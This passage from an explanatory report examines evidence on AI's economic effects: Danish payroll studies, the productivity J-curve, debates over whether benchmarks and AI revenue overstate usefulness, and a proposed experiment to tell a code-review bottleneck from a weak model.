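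The first version of the study, from 2025, estimated an average time saving of about 2.8% of working hours and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. Its confidence intervals ruled out average effects above 1% (FlowingData, 2025). The March 2026 update still finds no effect, but it rules out only average effects above 2%. It compares how pay and hours changed among chatbot users and similar non-users after chatbots arrived. It also found no effect among daily users or in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

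A 2.8% time saving would let people do about 2.9% more in the same hours. If employers had passed all of that gain on as higher pay, the study should have detected it. If they had passed on half, earnings would have risen by about 1.4%, which is within the updated interval. The payroll results are therefore good evidence against a large effect on wages, but they don't disprove the reported time savings.

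Pay is also an indirect measure of output, because employers may keep the benefit of AI or workers may take it as an easier day. Humlum and Vestergaard had data on companies' revenue only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether firms that adopted chatbots produced more. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Some of these tasks existed only because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Time spent supervising AI would reduce the net gain without appearing in payroll records.

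Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Too few users moved to affect the average, and those who did may have been ambitious people who would have changed jobs anyway.

Judging by American data, AI may affect hiring before it affects wages. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots, which makes AI a less likely cause there. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the evidence on current effects as inconclusive. A fall in employment also doesn't measure productivity,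 because a firm can stop hiring when it only expects AI to help.

The Danish records end before coding agents became common, so they can't show whether the much better models of 2026 have changed anything. They therefore offer little evidence about a trend gap.

### The productivity J-curve

New technology can lower a firm's measured productivity before it raises it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name. To benefit from a technology such as computers, firms have to retrain people and redesign their work. Doing so takes time away from making things to sell, and company accounts mostly don't count the new skills and procedures as output.

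Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a month. It moves ten workers to training and redesigning its procedures, while AI makes the other 90 workers 5% more productive. Output falls to 94.5 units. After the reorganisation, the ten workers return to production and all 100 make 20% more than at the start, so output rises to 120. Someone who measured the firm during the reorganisation would conclude that AI had made it less productive.

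Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark was in this early stage, because employers were investing in training and supervision without visible returns. The software company fits the J-curve less well, since the study by He and colleagues found no dip in output when developers adopted AI. Output rose immediately, with average gains of 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine. However, pull requests don't measure time spent on training and new procedures, so the study could miss the early investment that the J-curve describes.

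The main weakness of the J-curve explanation is that almost any disappointing result can be excused as an investment that hasn't produced returns yet. Testing it requires a time limit and a comparison between firms. Firms that reorganised early should eventually become more productive than similar firms that bought the same tools and changed little else. If that hadn't happened after several years, it would be hard to keep blaming the delay on reorganisation.

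### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving fast and consider AI transformative. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

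If organisations are slow to change, benchmarks can measure progress correctly while the economic effects arrive late. But if the gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work is growing, benchmarks that rely on automatic grading overstate how fast AI is improving at work in general, which is a trend gap. The evidence for slow organisational change is stronger. METR and Epoch AI have found that models do worse on open-ended tasks, but a difference measured at one moment doesn't show that the gap is widening, and agents' scores on real freelance projects have risen quickly.

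Benjamin Todd argues the opposite in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

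The FrontierMath result shows that benchmark scores rose faster than expected, but not whether those scores overstate usefulness. Todd's evidence on revenue is more relevant to that question, because customers have a reason to stop paying for tools that don't help them. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

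Revenue measures what customers spend, though, which can grow much faster than their output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about 20 times as much. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same months. If a developer costs the company $10,000 a month, a 9% gain in useful work would cover even the higher bill. Fast-growing AI revenue is therefore compatible with productivity gains that are modest compared with benchmark gains.

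Both Todd and Kapoor's group may be largely right. Forecasters can underestimate how well AI will do on tests and how much people will pay for it, while others underestimate how long organisations take to produce finished work with it.

### Telling a bottleneck from a weak model

The most direct test would be to add review capacity while keeping the model fixed. Researchers could randomly and independently assign extra reviewers and AI to teams, so that all four combinations exist. The test needs teams without AI because extra reviewers might help them too.

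| | Usual reviewers | Extra reviewers, if review is the bottleneck | Extra reviewers, if the model is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features shipped a month without AI | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Features shipped a month with AI | 11 | 16 | 12 |

In this invented example, AI seems to add only one feature a month under normal conditions. If review is the bottleneck, adding reviewers lets finished work through, and the benefit of AI grows to five features a month. If the model is weak, the extra reviewers mostly find faults that someone has to repair, and the benefit stays at one. Researchers could also improve the model while keeping review capacity fixed. If review is the bottleneck, queues would then grow longer and output would increase little.

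The two explanations overlap, because how much review code needs depends on how good the AI model is. Demirer and colleagues represent this with a separate quantity, the amount of AI output that a person can approve with one unit of effort. When a model makes fewer mistakes, reviewers can approve more with the same effort, which eases the bottleneck even if firms hire no more of them. Reviewers may also take a while to notice that a new model's code needs less checking. To distinguish necessary review from habit, researchers could have experts examine a random sample of AI-written changes in depth and count how many serious faults normal review had caught.

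The software company has already run a rough version of this test by replacing human reviewers with automated ones. Output kept rising and reverts did not become more common, which suggests that some human review had been delaying acceptable code. But faults can take months or years to cause an outage or make a project hard to change. If they turn up later in code that no person reviewed, the human reviewers had been doing necessary work, and the models were weaker than the merged pull requests suggested.
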